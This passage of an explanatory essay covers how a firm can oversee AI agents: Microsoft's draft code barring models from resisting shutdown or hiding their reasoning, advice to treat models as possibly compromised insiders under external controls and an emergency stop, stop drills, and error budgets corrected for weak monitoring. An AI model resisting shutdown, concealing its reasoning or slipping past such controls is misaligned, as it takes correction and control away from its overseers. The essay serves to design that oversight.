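Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its own models bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Authorized people must remain able to direct, change or shut down the models, and the code takes priority over users' wishes and particular tasks (Syzov, 2026, *Microsoft Tells Its AI Models Not to Hack Systems or Deceive People*, in Ukrainian). An agent told to pay every invoice by Friday would have to stop on Thursday if an authorized person told it to. Microsoft intends the code to guide development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils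 code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), so it is too early to know how well models will follow it.

A month later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, recommended in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that firms treat advanced models as they treat powerful insiders. He argues that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, even without malice. He therefore wants firms to assume that a model is compromised and keep the controls over its access and actions outside it, so that they don't depend on its obedience. He also recommends an emergency brake that lets an authorized person halt any model partway through its work.

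The two approaches work together because a model trained to accept shutdown will test the external controls less often. If they conflict, the retailer should rely on the external controls, since a payment system that rejects agents' requests stops them whether or not they obey. Microsoft benefits from Nadella's argument because it sells tools for managing agents, but accountants apply much the same reasoning to employees.

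Nadella says little about what happens to the work after a stop, although this often makes stopping unusable. Some actions can't be reversed by the time the order comes, such as a payment that a thief has already withdrawn. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also create new errors. If the agent has issued a refund but not recorded it, the next agent may issue it again.

Other processes may also depend on the stopped one. If the retailer halts all its supplier-payment agents, suppliers will withhold deliveries, the pricing agents will misread the empty shelves, and customers will cancel orders. A manager who foresees this may hesitate to halt the agents over one suspicious payment, even with full authority to do so.

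Someone also has to do the halted work. Handling all of the payments unit's actions by hand would take about 200 people, and the retailer has 20 reviewers. If it holds only changes of bank details, ten reviewers can handle the 500 cases a day by phone while the rest of the unit keeps running. Chin and colleagues point out that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. Here the retailer gives up processing bank changes quickly to keep control of its money.

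A firm can test whether a stop is usable by trying it. Telukunta and colleagues recommend separate stop switches for the whole fleet and for groups of agents, with quarterly drills in which staff record how long each stop takes. The retailer could halt one unit for an hour on a quiet morning and count how many cases pile up, which other agents fail, and how many cases the staff can finish by hand. The drill would annoy some customers, but much less than using the stop for the first time during a theft.

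### Whether people can still do the work

Plans to hand work back to people depend on the firm still employing people who can do it. The best-known business case is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024, Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people for customer service again.

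Klarna kept its assistant, which continued to handle most chats. The case shows that a firm can rebuild some human capacity when it has months to do so and the skills are common. It doesn't show whether the people who remained had lost any skill, because Klarna published no measurements of that. Rebuilding over months would also be too slow for a retailer that needs 200 people on Monday morning.

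Medicine offers better evidence on loss of skill. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps. It compares examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, 1,443 in all. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

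These were experienced doctors, and the drop appeared within months. But the researchers did not assign examinations at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of it. The doctors also kept performing colonoscopies themselves. Staff who stop handling refunds altogether might lose more skill, or they might relearn a simpler task in a day. Firms have reason to test their staff, but they can't predict the result from this study.

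Randomized trials can establish cause. In one, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI assistant for fraction problems and then took it away. Those people solved 57% of the problems that followed, while people who had worked without AI from the start solved 73%. The AI group was also more likely to give up.

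Participants used the assistant for only about ten minutes, so they almost certainly did not forget how fractions work. They may instead have become less willing to make an effort. The trials therefore provide little evidence about a clerk who has relied on agents for two years. They are more relevant to the first hour after a halt, when reviewers who have been approving agents' work have to do it themselves.

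The retailer could have each reviewer spend half a day a month, or between 2% and 3% of their time, handling cases from start to finish without agents. This would show managers how many cases a person can finish in an hour, which they need to know before they plan a halt.

### Reversing the damage and changing the rule

When the manager blocks new changes in drift A, 450 false account numbers are still in the records. To find them, the retailer can compare the payment system's list of changes with the phone company's log and pick out every change without a confirming call, so it doesn't need to sample. Nine reviewers could phone the 450 suppliers in a day and restore the old details.

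How much money is gone depends on when the retailer pays its suppliers. If it pays each one every 30 days, with the dates spread evenly, a bad change that is 2.25 days old on average has a 7.5% chance of having led to a payment. That makes about 34 payments, some of which the bank may be able to recall. A thief who knows when an invoice is due would have a better chance of being paid by writing just before the due date.

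The retailer could protect most of the money by holding the first payment to any changed account for five days. The whole loop of detecting, escalating and intervening takes 4.5 days, so managers would usually block the changes before any payment went out. In general, a firm can keep an action reversible by delaying its final step for longer than its loop takes. Honest suppliers who change banks would get their money late, but a firm that shortens its loop can also shorten the hold.

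Some actions can't be undone but can be offset. For example, a second invoice can cancel a wrong one, and a credit can make up for an overcharge. Telukunta and colleagues recommend planning such compensating actions in advance and building them into the systems that agents use. Other actions can't be fully offset, such as emailing a customer's address to a stranger.

The retailer also has to change the rule that let the agents skip the phone call. The quickest fix is to add a line to their instructions, but the lasting one is for the payment system's owner to make the system refuse unconfirmed changes. If a model update caused the fault, restoring the old version may help. Telukunta and colleagues advise restoring code, prompts and policies as a unit, because nobody has tested the old model with the new instructions. The supplier may also have withdrawn the old model, so the retailer should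 find out beforehand how long each version will remain available.

Firms can easily skip revising their policies once the emergency is over. In IBM's survey of Europe and the Middle East, only a minority of the organizations affected by an AI incident reported changing their policy afterwards. Nadella wants firms to tell those affected what went wrong, which controls failed and how to prevent a repeat. The retailer could keep an incident open until someone has named the rule that changed or explained why none needed to.

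### Error budgets

After the repair, managers have to decide how much freedom to give back to the agents. They could use an error budget, which widens or narrows that freedom according to the agents' record. Telukunta and colleagues calculate the budget as

(1 − target) × number of decisions.

The retailer's agents take 100,000 actions a day, and its target is for 99.9% of them to be free of serious errors. That allows 100 serious errors a day, or 3,000 in 30 days. Managers may let agents handle new kinds of case only while some of this allowance remains.

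Drift A produces exactly 100 serious errors a day. If the agents made no others, they would meet the target while sending suppliers' money to thieves. The retailer can avoid this by setting budgets for narrower groups of decisions. The same target applied to the 500 daily changes of bank details allows 15 errors in 30 days, and drift A produces that many in under four hours.

A budget also has a serious flaw if it counts only detected errors, because agents then get more freedom when detection gets worse. Reviewers who check a random 1% of changes find about one of the 100 bad changes a day, so the retailer appears to have used 1% of its daily budget. If it dismissed half its reviewers, the rest would find about one every two days, and the retailer would appear to have used only 0.5%.

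To correct for this, the retailer can estimate the true number of errors as

errors found / (coverage × recall).

If reviewers check 1% of cases and recognize every bad action, finding one error a day implies 100 errors a day. With half as many reviewers, coverage falls to 0.5% and they find an average of 0.5 errors a day, which still implies 100. The formula applies only to randomly chosen cases, so the retailer has to leave out errors found through its monitor's flags or correct for them separately.

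The estimate for a single day is very rough, because reviewers may find no errors or three by chance. Over 30 days they would find 30, give or take five or six, which implies 3,000 errors in total, give or take 550. If they found none in 30,000 reviews, the retailer could say with 95% confidence only that there were fewer than about ten errors a day.

Recall is harder to establish than coverage. If the retailer assumes that reviewers recognize 80% of bad changes when they recognize only 20%, it will estimate 25 errors a day instead of 100. If they recognize none, the count will be zero, and scaling can't correct it. The retailer therefore needs to plant test cases among the reviewers' work as well as the monitor's.

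If agents lose freedom whenever reviewers find an error, their operations manager has a reason to want fewer reviews. The two reviewers who report to the board should therefore calculate the budget.
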